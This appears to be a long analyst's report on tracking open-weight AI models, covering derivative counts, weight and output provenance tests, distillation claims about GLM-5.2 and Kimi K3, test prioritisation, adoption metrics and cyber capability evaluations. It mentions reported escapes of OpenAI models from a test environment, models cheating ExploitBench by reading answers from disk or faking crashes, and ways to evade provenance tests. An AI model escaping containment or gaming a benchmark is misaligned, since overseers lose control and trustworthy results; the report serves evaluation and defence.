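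凤凰网 cites Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report as counting more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen. This is consistent with Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, which counted 151,448 and put growth at roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. At that rate, the total would grow to between about 171,000 and 174,000 over the 108 days from 14 August to 30 November.

Alibaba's own figures are nearly twice as high. Fortune (2026) reported that the company claimed more than 300,000 derived models in August, and its chairman gave a figure above 330,000 in November, according to 聯合新聞網's *開源才能普及！蔡崇信：開源有助縮小各地間的智慧鴻溝*. A looser definition could explain much of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models with Qwen as their base but more than 200,000 repositories tagged with its name, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. Alibaba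 may also include models on ModelScope, its own hub. Neither report of Alibaba's figures explains how the company counted, so the lower figure is safer to use, with a note that it covers only Hugging Face.

Even the lower figure depends on what uploaders declare. *hf derivatives monthly* shows no merged models for any of the 20 organisations it lists. People do publish merges on the hub, so its counting method has probably missed them.

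Intermediate copies can also hide a model's origin. Constellation Research's extract lists Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune copies, as the third-largest source of derived models. A developer who starts from Unsloth's copy of Qwen may name only Unsloth, so the analyst has to follow the chain back to find the original. Large companies publish such copies too. 华尔街见闻 reported that AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in the first seven months of 2026 but released no original base model of that size.

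Declarations of a base model are least reliable for the suspicious uploads that matter most to threat analysts, because an uploader with something to hide can leave the field blank or name a different model. For these uploads, analysts need evidence from the model itself.

### Comparing weights

File hashes identify only exact copies. Two models with different hashes may still have the same weights if someone converted the files to another format or split them differently. To check, the analyst can load both models and compare their weights block by block.

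To detect an altered copy, the analyst can treat two corresponding blocks as long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists are the same apart from overall scale. Two independent random lists of 16.8 million numbers will typically score within about 0.0002 of zero, because the expected spread of the score is one divided by the square root of 16.8 million. A lightly fine-tuned copy will score close to 1. Training can give unrelated models some shared structure, so the analyst should also measure pairs known to be unrelated.

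Someone can defeat a direct comparison of weights by reordering the copied model's internal units. Many of these units can swap places without changing the model's answers, provided that their incoming and outgoing connections move with them. The copy's weights then no longer line up with the original's.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) presents two tests of whether a pair of models began training from separate random weights. The first makes reshuffled versions of one model that would have been equally likely if the two were independent, then checks whether the real pair is more similar than the reshuffled pairs. On 21 open-weight models (210 pairs), it found every related pair. However, it relies on assumptions about how developers trained the models, and deliberately reordering a model's weights can defeat it. The second test matches the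 models' internal activity, so it still works after reordering and even some changes of structure, but it doesn't give an exact probability of a false match. It traced parts of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, the larger model that Meta cut down to make it.

Analysts can extend pairwise comparison to a whole family. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen measure the distance between each pair of models' weights and connect close relatives. They infer which is the parent partly from the number of extreme weights, which changes steadily during training, and then find the tree that best fits the distances and inferred directions. A tree gives each model one parent, so it can't properly represent a merge. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 models to about 4.5 trillion for three million, so analysts would first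 have to group models by structure.

Weight comparison also requires both sets of files, which rules out closed models and suspect models that are available only through a host.

### Comparing outputs

When a suspect model's weights aren't available, an analyst can test whether its answers resemble the source model's more closely than an unrelated model's would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only the ability to query each model. The test compares the similarity of the two models' outputs with a baseline from unrelated models, and corrects statistically for the many comparisons involved.

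In a hypothetical version, the analyst sends 1,000 prompts to each model and records the next token. The suspect agrees with the source on 640 prompts, while the most similar unrelated model agrees with it on 450. The difference is 0.19, and its standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) is:

√(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The difference is almost nine standard errors, far more than chance would explain, but it would still be misleading if the comparison models were poorly chosen. Two independent models that both specialise in Python code may agree more often than either does with a general chatbot, so the baseline should include other Python models.

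Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two benchmarks covering more than 600 models in total. The test flagged 80–90% of the derived models (its recall), and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived (its precision). The largest model tested had four billion parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 250 times as many, and the results may not hold at that size.

*Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the source model's logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, but needs only text replies from the suspect model. This suits an analyst who has downloaded GLM-5.2 and wants to know whether a criminal chatbot runs on it. The method counts two models as related if they are identical or if one descends from the other, so a match wouldn't reveal which version the chatbot uses. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test, but a criminal service could do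 so by filtering unusual prompts or rewriting the replies.

### False matches across a whole hub

A test that performs well on a benchmark can be nearly useless for searching a model hub. If it wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models to the source, it would produce 30,000 false matches across three million unrelated models.

The table compares a benchmark with a hub-wide search, assuming that each includes 500 models truly derived from the source and that the test finds 85% of them.

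| | Benchmark | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models | 500 | 500 |
| Unrelated models | 500 | 3,000,000 |
| Correct matches | 425 | 425 |
| False matches | 5 | 30,000 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 98.8% | 1.4% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but precision drops sharply because unrelated models vastly outnumber derived ones on the hub. For the same reason, the precision that Nikolić and colleagues measured wouldn't apply to a hub-wide search. Half of the matches would be correct only if the false-match rate fell to about one in 7,000.

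Narrowing the search first is usually easier. The files that describe a model's structure are small and show the number of layers, the size of each block and the vocabulary. If these files rule out all but 20,000 of the unrelated models, the same test gives 200 false matches alongside its 425 correct ones, so 68% of the matches are correct. The analyst can then compare weights for those 625 models. This screening will miss any copy whose maker changed its structure.

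A second output test would also help. Two tests with independent 1% error rates would leave 300 false matches out of three million. Real tests may make the same errors, for instance on models trained on similar text, and would then leave more than 300.

### The claims about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Distillation is harder to prove than copied weights because the student model need not share any weights with the teacher. In June 2026, researchers at Graphistry, a company that had tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", two closed American models. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports the claim but gives no technical evidence for it. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Strong scores alone are poor evidence of distillation, since a developer could also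 achieve them through better training or more computing power.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article includes neither evidence for the allegation nor a reply from Moonshot.

Kimi K3's test scores support an indirect argument that it was trained on Claude's answers. It does well on general tests but scored only 32.2% on a test of exploit development, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models with their system-level safeguards off. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get few examples of that work. A model trained on those answers could therefore match Claude at general programming and still be weak at writing exploits.

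The argument is plausible, but the same scores could have other causes. Moonshot may have trained the model less on exploits. CAISI's measurements also show Chinese models behind American ones on cyber tasks since early 2025, so the gap is older than Kimi K3. If an analyst initially put the chance of distillation at 50%, and thought this pattern was 80% likely with distillation and 60% likely without it, seeing the pattern would raise their estimate to only 57%.

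Similar answers are weak evidence for the same reason. Developers train on many of the same websites, textbooks and problem sets, and text written by popular chatbots is now common online. A model can pick up Claude's phrasing, or even call itself Claude, even if its developer never deliberately collected Claude's answers. The provenance tests don't solve this, because an outsider could use *Stemma*'s method only if Anthropic supplied Fable's logits, and a fair baseline for any output test would require models trained on similar data without Fable's outputs.

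Rare mistakes that two models share are more informative. In 2024 the Chinese developer ModelBest accused a team that included Stanford students of copying one of its models to make Llama3-V. Both models could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo strips, and they made the same errors. ModelBest had never published the scans it trained on, which ruled out ordinary public training data as the explanation. Two members of the team apologised and withdrew Llama3-V. Shared errors alone can't distinguish copied weights from distillation, but comparing the weights could.

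For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the most direct evidence would be closed developers' account records showing that accounts linked to Z.ai or Moonshot systematically collected answers on a large scale. Z.ai's and Moonshot's training data could confirm that they used those answers. A closed developer could also give suspected accounts unusual but harmless answers, then check whether a later model reproduces them. Until someone publishes such evidence, the catalogue should record both claims as allegations, with the claimant and date, and leave the base-model field unchanged.

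## Choosing which models to test and when

A full round of tests takes weeks of staff time, so a team can test only a few of the models in its catalogue. A new model may be worth testing because it is more capable than any earlier open-weight model, or because it brings an existing capability to cheaper hardware and more people. These two reasons lead to different choices.

### A new maximum or wider access

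Which of Z.ai's two August 2026 models to test first depends on the analyst's concern. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and scored 48.6 on the general intelligence index that Interconnects displays in its Artifacts Hub. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and scored 46.2. An analyst looking for a new high in capability would test GLM-5.3 first, while one worried about access might start with Flash, which scored nearly as high with less than half the parameters.

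The reason for testing also affects how to test. To see whether a model sets a new maximum for capability, the analyst compares it with the best open-weight model so far, using uncompressed weights, the highest reasoning setting and a generous token budget. To measure access, the analyst picks a level of performance that already worries defenders, such as reaching a certain step in a simulated attack, and looks for the cheapest model that achieves it. The main candidates are then compressed copies and small models, which rarely lead a ranking.

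For its July 2026 comparison, AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for their "candidacy to lead open weight cyber capability" at the time of release. That criterion suits a search for a new maximum, because nobody knows which model leads until someone has tested it. V4-Pro was well behind GLM-5.2 on the long simulated attack, but testing it was still useful for judging access. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

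The criterion covers only cyber capability, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A team concerned with biology would need its own criterion and would probably produce a different list.

### What an analyst can tell on release day

Size is the easiest signal to check, but it is one of the weakest. On the same Artifacts Hub page, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 45.6 with 125 billion parameters, while K2-Horizon scored 37.8 with 375 billion. Size can rule out very small models as candidates for a new maximum, but it doesn't rank large ones well.

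The developer's own scores are more informative, provided the analyst reads the settings. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, slightly above the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also gives results for ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, under limits of two and six hours. Z.ai rescaled these limits by each model's speed in tokens per second, so they differ from actual elapsed time. An article by the Italian IT company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, interprets this as giving every model the same number of tokens. Z.ai's footnote could also mean that each model got two hours at its usual speed. In that case, GLM-5.3 could have produced up to 828,000 tokens at 115 tokens per second, and Kimi K3 up to 288,000 at 40 tokens per second.

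On another exploit test, ExploitBench, Z.ai's card lists 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, which match the 24% and 32% that AISI and CAISI had published in July. But in a footnote, Z.ai says only that it ran GLM-5.3, so it may have copied the older models' scores. The match is therefore little help in judging GLM-5.3's own score.

A model's lineage shows which earlier results are relevant. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to post-training. GLM-5.3 is still worth testing despite the shared base, because GLM-5.2 led open-weight models on AISI's cyber tests until Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and a large enough improvement could put GLM-5.3 in the lead.

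Specialised training is probably the best reason to move a model up the list. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at writing exploits also grew, more than the company had intended. So when a developer mentions training on one part of an attack, the other parts are worth testing too. Developers don't always mention such training, though, and Z.ai did not disclose the training data specific to GLM-5.3.

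Access to a model depends mostly on the hardware it needs. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights are about 1,500 gigabytes. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, which implies a heavily compressed copy and is still far more than a normal laptop can handle. The minimum can fall quickly when others publish smaller copies, so the analyst should check it again after the first week.

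Since December 2026, analysts have also been able to use the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which compares how open-weight and closed models handle harmful and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The index is of limited use for choosing what to test because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals.

### Measuring adoption

On release day there is almost no adoption to measure. The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which Artifacts Hub displays, gives its first score after seven days. It compares a model's downloads with those of other models of similar size at the same age. *The ATOM Report* defines it as:

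RAM = D ÷ C

D is the model's total downloads a given number of days after release. C is the tenth-highest total at the same age among leading models in its size class. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model had at that age.

Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, had 385,000 downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models with at least 250 billion parameters was about 218,000, so its score was:

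385,000 ÷ 218,000 ≈ 1.77

That looks like a success, but CAISI concluded that the model had not had wide adoption. A month after release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only 10% as much as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than 5% as much as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both findings can be right because they use different comparisons. RAM compares Kimi K2 Thinking with the tenth-ranked large model, while CAISI compared it with two of the most popular open releases ever. (CAISI probably counted both sizes of gpt-oss together, since 385,000 is about 14% of the larger version's first-month total.)

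RAM adjusts for model size because small models attract more downloads. For models with one to five billion parameters, the 30-day cutoff was 500,000 downloads. A four-billion-parameter model with 400,000 downloads would score 0.8, less than half of Kimi K2 Thinking's score, despite having more downloads. The adjustment helps an analyst spot an unusually popular large model. It is less helpful for judging access, because far more people can run the small model, so the analyst should also record the raw download count.

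The definition has changed, too. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) divided a model's downloads by the median for the top ten models in its class. Under that version, gpt-oss-120b scored 43 after a week. It now scores about 19 with the same downloads, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

### Why downloads don't count users

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls this count "a very noisy metric". A software company's automated tests may fetch the same model many times a day, and bots add more requests. GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads on 2 September, according to noze, and about 410,000 on an Artifacts Hub page from shortly afterwards. Much of that rise more likely came from repeated automated requests than from 300,000 new people whose computers have enough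 memory to run the model.

Other errors make the download count too low. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and downloads from ModelScope don't appear in Hugging Face's figures. Downloads of someone else's compressed copy don't count towards the original either. On 2 September, Unsloth's compressed copies of GLM-5.3 had 74,544 downloads, almost as many as Z.ai's own files.

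*The ATOM Report* defends downloads as a measure because they correlate strongly with other data on use. Downloads seem reasonable for tracking trends across many models, but they can be badly misleading for a single model. Tencent's Hy4 preview scored only 0.06 on RAM despite heavy use on OpenRouter. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, reached 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens by January without a comparable rise in downloads.

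Even accurate download counts would be a weak guide to criminal use, because a group needs only one download, or none if somebody passes it a copy. High adoption is a reason to test a model sooner, but capable models are worth testing even if few people use them.

### What a round of tests costs

AISI's published limits are enough for a rough budget. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt:

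70 × 5 × 2.5 million = 875 million tokens

This is a maximum, since a model may stop before it reaches the limit. AISI also ran a simulated network attack ten times for most models, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It estimated that one run cost $46 for GLM-5.2, $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table multiplies those figures by ten and applies the same average price per token to the short tasks.

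| Model | Ten range runs | Short tasks, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $460 | about $400 | about $860 |
| Opus 4.6 | $850 | about $740 | about $1,590 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12 | about $10 | about $22 |

The figures in the column for short tasks are less certain because the average price per token depends on the mix of token types. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai charges $0.26 per million tokens of input it has already stored and $4.40 per million tokens of output. During a long attack, the model rereads a lot of earlier text at the lower price, which may not happen in a short task.

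AISI also cautions that the real computing costs may vary, because its estimates use the developers' advertised prices but it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

More demanding tests cost more, but still not much. AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens for each. That is 4.8 billion tokens, or about $2,200 at GLM-5.2's average price. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

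These figures leave out the cost of the staff who set up the tests, retry refusals and work out whether a failure came from the model or the software. If two people spent three weeks on one model at a hypothetical $100 an hour, their time would cost $24,000, about 28 times as much as GLM-5.2's tokens. *Four weeks of open weights* listed fifteen notable releases. Testing all of them at these rates would cost about $13,000 in tokens and $360,000 in staff time, so teams still need to choose which models to test even though tokens are cheap. A team that can't send private test tasks to an outside host would also have to pay for its own servers.

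### How long assessments take

| Model | Launch | Result | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI published its findings on 17 July | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | AISI and CAISI published a preliminary result on 23 July | 7 |

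The 36-day delay for Kimi K2 Thinking is counted to publication, but the 22-day delay for GLM-5.2 is counted to the completed assessment. Counted to publication, the GLM-5.2 delay was 31 days. Part of each delay came after testing. CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 findings nine days after completing them. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November, so at least twelve days passed before it published the result.

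Private companies can get results faster if they test less. On 25 June, nine days after GLM-5.2 was released, Axios reported results from Graphistry and Semgrep. Their tests covered security investigations and finding vulnerabilities, whereas CAISI also assessed general capabilities and safeguards.

The Kimi K3 result came quickly for the same reason. According to NIST, the model's hosting setup limited the institutes to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate is less certain than those for the other models. But they published it four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, whereas GLM-5.2 had already been available to download for a month when CAISI published its findings.

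A team can get some of both benefits by testing in stages. It might read the documentation on the first day, run a small set of tests in the first week and then decide whether to start a full assessment. It can reconsider a rejected model if its RAM score is high after 7 or 30 days, or if someone publishes a copy that runs on much cheaper hardware.

Outsiders may now find these delays harder to measure. CAISI no longer publishes its reports on AI systems, and Congress began to question that change in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Unpublished assessments may still help officials, but most defenders won't see them.

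### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai uploaded GLM-5.2's weights on launch day under the permissive MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. When it launched GLM-5.3 as a paid service on 14 August 2026, however, it held back the weights for two weeks, saying it needed to test and strengthen the safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

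Sources give three dates for the release of GLM-5.3's weights: 25 August (noze), 28 August (KIberblick) and 4 September (Artifacts Hub). The September date can't be right, because noze had already recorded more than 94,000 downloads on 2 September. Artifacts Hub also showed a seven-day adoption score for GLM-5.3 when another model with the same listed release date did not yet have one.

The best-supported release date for GLM-5.3's weights is 28 August, two weeks after launch. KIberblick reported the release the next day. The DeepLearning.AI article also counts against 25 August, because in the week Z.ai released Flash, which Artifacts Hub dates to 26 August, it described the weights as still to come. Z.ai may have created the repository privately on 25 August and opened it three days later, which would explain why noze gives the earlier date. With a 28 August release, GLM-5.3's weights followed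 Flash by two days, not the nine that Artifacts Hub's dates imply.

The licence is easier to settle because noze read the licence file. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which closely follows the MIT text but adds one condition. A company that sells access to hosted models and has group revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Flash and GLM-5.2 have the plain MIT licence, which probably explains any confusion. The extra condition may affect which large cloud companies offer GLM-5.3, but it doesn't apply to small hosting companies, and criminals would ignore it.

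It is hard to tell what the two weeks achieved, because the model card does not report what the safety evaluation found or whether Z.ai changed the weights as a result. The card lists the same CyberGym score, 84.5%, that Z.ai announced at launch. If the company changed the model after that announcement, the published scores may describe the earlier version.

### Testing before the weights are out

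Early access is most valuable because nobody can recall the weights after they are released. If testers find a dangerous capability before then, the developer can delay the release or change the model, and defenders get a few extra days or weeks to prepare.

A hosted model tested before release may differ from the weights people eventually download. Mistral kept training Mistral Large 4 after opening its preview, and Z.ai said it would strengthen GLM-5.3's controls before release. A hosted version may also have filters or settings that don't come with the weights. Testers can't fine-tune it freely, and they have to send their tasks to the developer's servers, where a held-out benchmark may not stay private.

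Some findings from a hosted preview are more likely than others to hold after release, and refusal rates are the least likely to. A preview completing a difficult attack is a good reason to warn defenders, since further training may improve the model and users can remove any refusals added before release. A poor result is less useful because filters, unfinished training or a limited selection of tests could have lowered the score.

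For an important model, it makes sense to test the preview and then repeat a small part of the test on the published weights. With AISI's limits, 20 of the 70 short tasks would need at most 250 million tokens, or about $115 at GLM-5.2's average price. Five attempts at each task would give 100 results per version. If the preview succeeded in 60 of them, the standard error of the difference between the versions would be at most about:

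√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

A change of five percentage points could easily be chance, but a change of 20 points would almost certainly mean the versions differ, and the team should then repeat the full test. Repeating only 20 tasks would miss smaller changes, or changes in skills those tasks don't cover.

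## Testing the capabilities of released weights

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, so the tester tries to give the model every fair chance to succeed. With released weights, the tester also has to run the model, and a mistake in running it can look like a lack of skill. Testers don't yet agree on how to avoid such mistakes. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

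### Preparing the files and the test system

The tester downloads the weights from the developer's own repository and compares their hashes with those on the hub. A mismatch means the download is incomplete or altered. Some older weight file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, and some repositories include extra code that the model needs. It's safer to use the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and labels, and to read any extra code before running it.

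For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use the developers' APIs or other hosting companies, which might have given different results, especially for safeguards.

The test system should have no connection to the internet or to the tester's other computers. In a cyber test the model tries to break into systems, and poor isolation could let it reach a real one. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face. An open connection can also spoil the result, because the model might find a published solution online. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI disabled internet access throughout its tests on Zero Energy,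 the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into.

The barriers inside a test network need checking too. A router error in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had meant the models to break in from outside first, though they still had no login details. A tester can look for such errors by trying the forbidden connections by hand before the first run.

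### Serving the model and checking the configuration

Serving a model means running its weights so that it can answer requests from the test software. To serve DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used cloud servers with Nvidia H200 and B200 data-centre processors. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for how much text the model could handle at once, how long each reply could be and how random the choice of tokens should be. It also used the recommended system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it and set its reasoning effort to maximum.

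GPU memory limits how the tester can serve a large model. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, or 141 per GPU. GLM-5.2 shares its base model with GLM-5.3, so its uncompressed weights should also take up about 1,500 gigabytes and need two servers. The FP8 version would take up about 750 gigabytes and fit on one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It would need three such servers even at one byte per parameter.

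CAISI tested the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. That is reasonable for measuring what users get, but a tester looking for the model's maximum capability has to make sure that the FP8 compression did not reduce it.

CAISI checks its set-up for errors by running a test for which the developer has published a score. It reproduced DeepSeek's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. A difference of a point or two can come from normal variation between runs, but a drop as large as gpt-oss-120b's on Azure would be a clear sign of a fault.

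GPQA-Diamond consists of short questions, so it could miss the problems with long inputs that compression sometimes causes. A careful tester would also run a few long tasks at both levels of precision and compare the results.

Small differences in prompt wording can also affect scores. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how GLM-5.2 should lay out its explanation, answer and confidence. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. An analyst who saw only the lower scores could have mistaken a formatting problem for weaker mathematical ability.

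### Choosing the scaffold and budget

An agent scaffold lets a model take actions as well as write text. CAISI used the ReAct agent in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. In each cycle, the model writes reasoning and requests an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

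A better scaffold can greatly change a result. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on the scaffold's tools, instructions and structure raised one leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using only about 13% of the tokens it needed with an unoptimised one.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* gives a more extreme case. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far they could get through a network intrusion unaided. When it then gave the 15th-ranked model a scaffold built for attacks, that model matched the leader.

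The same change can also help one model and hurt another. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) sent models reminders during a test of exploit writing, for instance when they had gone fifty turns without submitting anything. With the reminders, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the middle stage of the test on 22 software flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, while API failures that cut its attempts short became about three times as common.

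Testers should use the same scaffold for every model when comparing models, but tune the scaffold to the model when measuring the most it can do. AISI did no special tuning for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro in its July comparison, and says its results probably understate the models' maximum capability slightly.

The budget limits how long the model can keep trying. A time limit favours models on fast servers. Lee and Brumley note that in ExploitGym some models got about eight times as many turns as others within the same two hours. They instead gave every model 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. A turn limit is still somewhat uneven, because some models write about three times as much per turn as others.

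CAISI limits most agent tasks by weighted tokens. Each token that the model writes counts in full, each new input token counts as 0.23, and each input token the model processes, including those it rereads, counts as 0.02. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens and receives 200,000 tokens of new input. Because it rereads the conversation at every step, it processes 15 million input tokens in total:

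100,000 + 0.23 × 200,000 + 0.02 × 15,000,000 = 446,000

That run would just fit within CAISI's limit of 500,000 weighted tokens per task in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. CAISI allows one million for its capture-the-flag tasks. These limits aren't comparable with AISI's 2.5 million tokens per attempt, because AISI doesn't weight tokens the same way.

### Question sets and narrow cyber tasks

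Question sets test knowledge and reasoning that a model can show in a single answer. They are cheap to run and easy to score, but they are a poor guide to how a model handles a long task. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the question set GPQA-Diamond and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. The same models scored 21.4% and 57.2% on ExploitBench, a difference an analyst would have missed with only the GPQA-Diamond results.

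Models may also have seen public questions or similar ones in training, so CAISI includes held-out benchmarks. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On CAISI's private PortBench, where the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, well behind both Opus 4.8 at 60.7% and the older Opus 4.6. The PortBench result gives analysts a reason not to accept Z.ai's claim, but the wider gap doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public problems, because the two tests require different skills.

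Narrow cyber tasks, such as AISI's 70 short ones, each measure a separate skill. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them:

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks in the 70-task set |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
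| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Results by difficulty level show whether a model's average comes mostly from easy tasks. A hypothetical model that solved every task at the two lower levels and none above would score 43 out of 70, or 61%, which could sound more worrying than it is. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels, so its average did not depend on easy tasks alone.

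Even the expert tasks test one skill at a time. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that capture-the-flag challenges are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems and include little defensive monitoring. AISI began building larger simulations for this reason.

### Exploit-development benchmarks

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to do something the software's makers did not intend. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building one. Lee and Brumley chose 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives the vulnerable software, a short description of the flaw and the official fix, so the benchmark does not test whether the model can discover new flaws.

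Many earlier tests counted a crash as success, but ExploitBench has 16 milestones, which Lee and Brumley group into five stages. The model has to run the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside V8, get past V8's protective boundary and run code of its choice. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, is the most serious because it lets an attacker take over the program.

The scoring software gives the model a new random challenge each time, so the model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer. Lee and Brumley also had to stop two kinds of cheating they saw in early versions: reading the expected answers from disk and making the program exit in a way that looked like a crash.

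CAISI's ExploitBench score is the percentage of available flags that a model captures, so a model can score 32% without building a single complete exploit. If all 16 flags applied to all 41 flaws, a score of 32% would mean capturing about 210 of 656 flags. That is about five per flaw, which is the number of flags in the first two stages.

Published scores from different testers may not be comparable. Lee and Brumley give a model credit for any flag it captures in at least one of three attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of capturing a flag on each independent attempt, its chance of capturing it at least once in three is:

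1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and ran it with the reminders, whereas Lee and Brumley's main results come from runs without them.

### "The Last Ones" and other cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network with about 20 computers in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI records which step it reaches and whether it finishes.

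AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. A newer checkpoint later completed six of ten. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can change estimates of frontier capability even without a new release. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the 100-million-token limit, so a larger budget would probably have improved its results.

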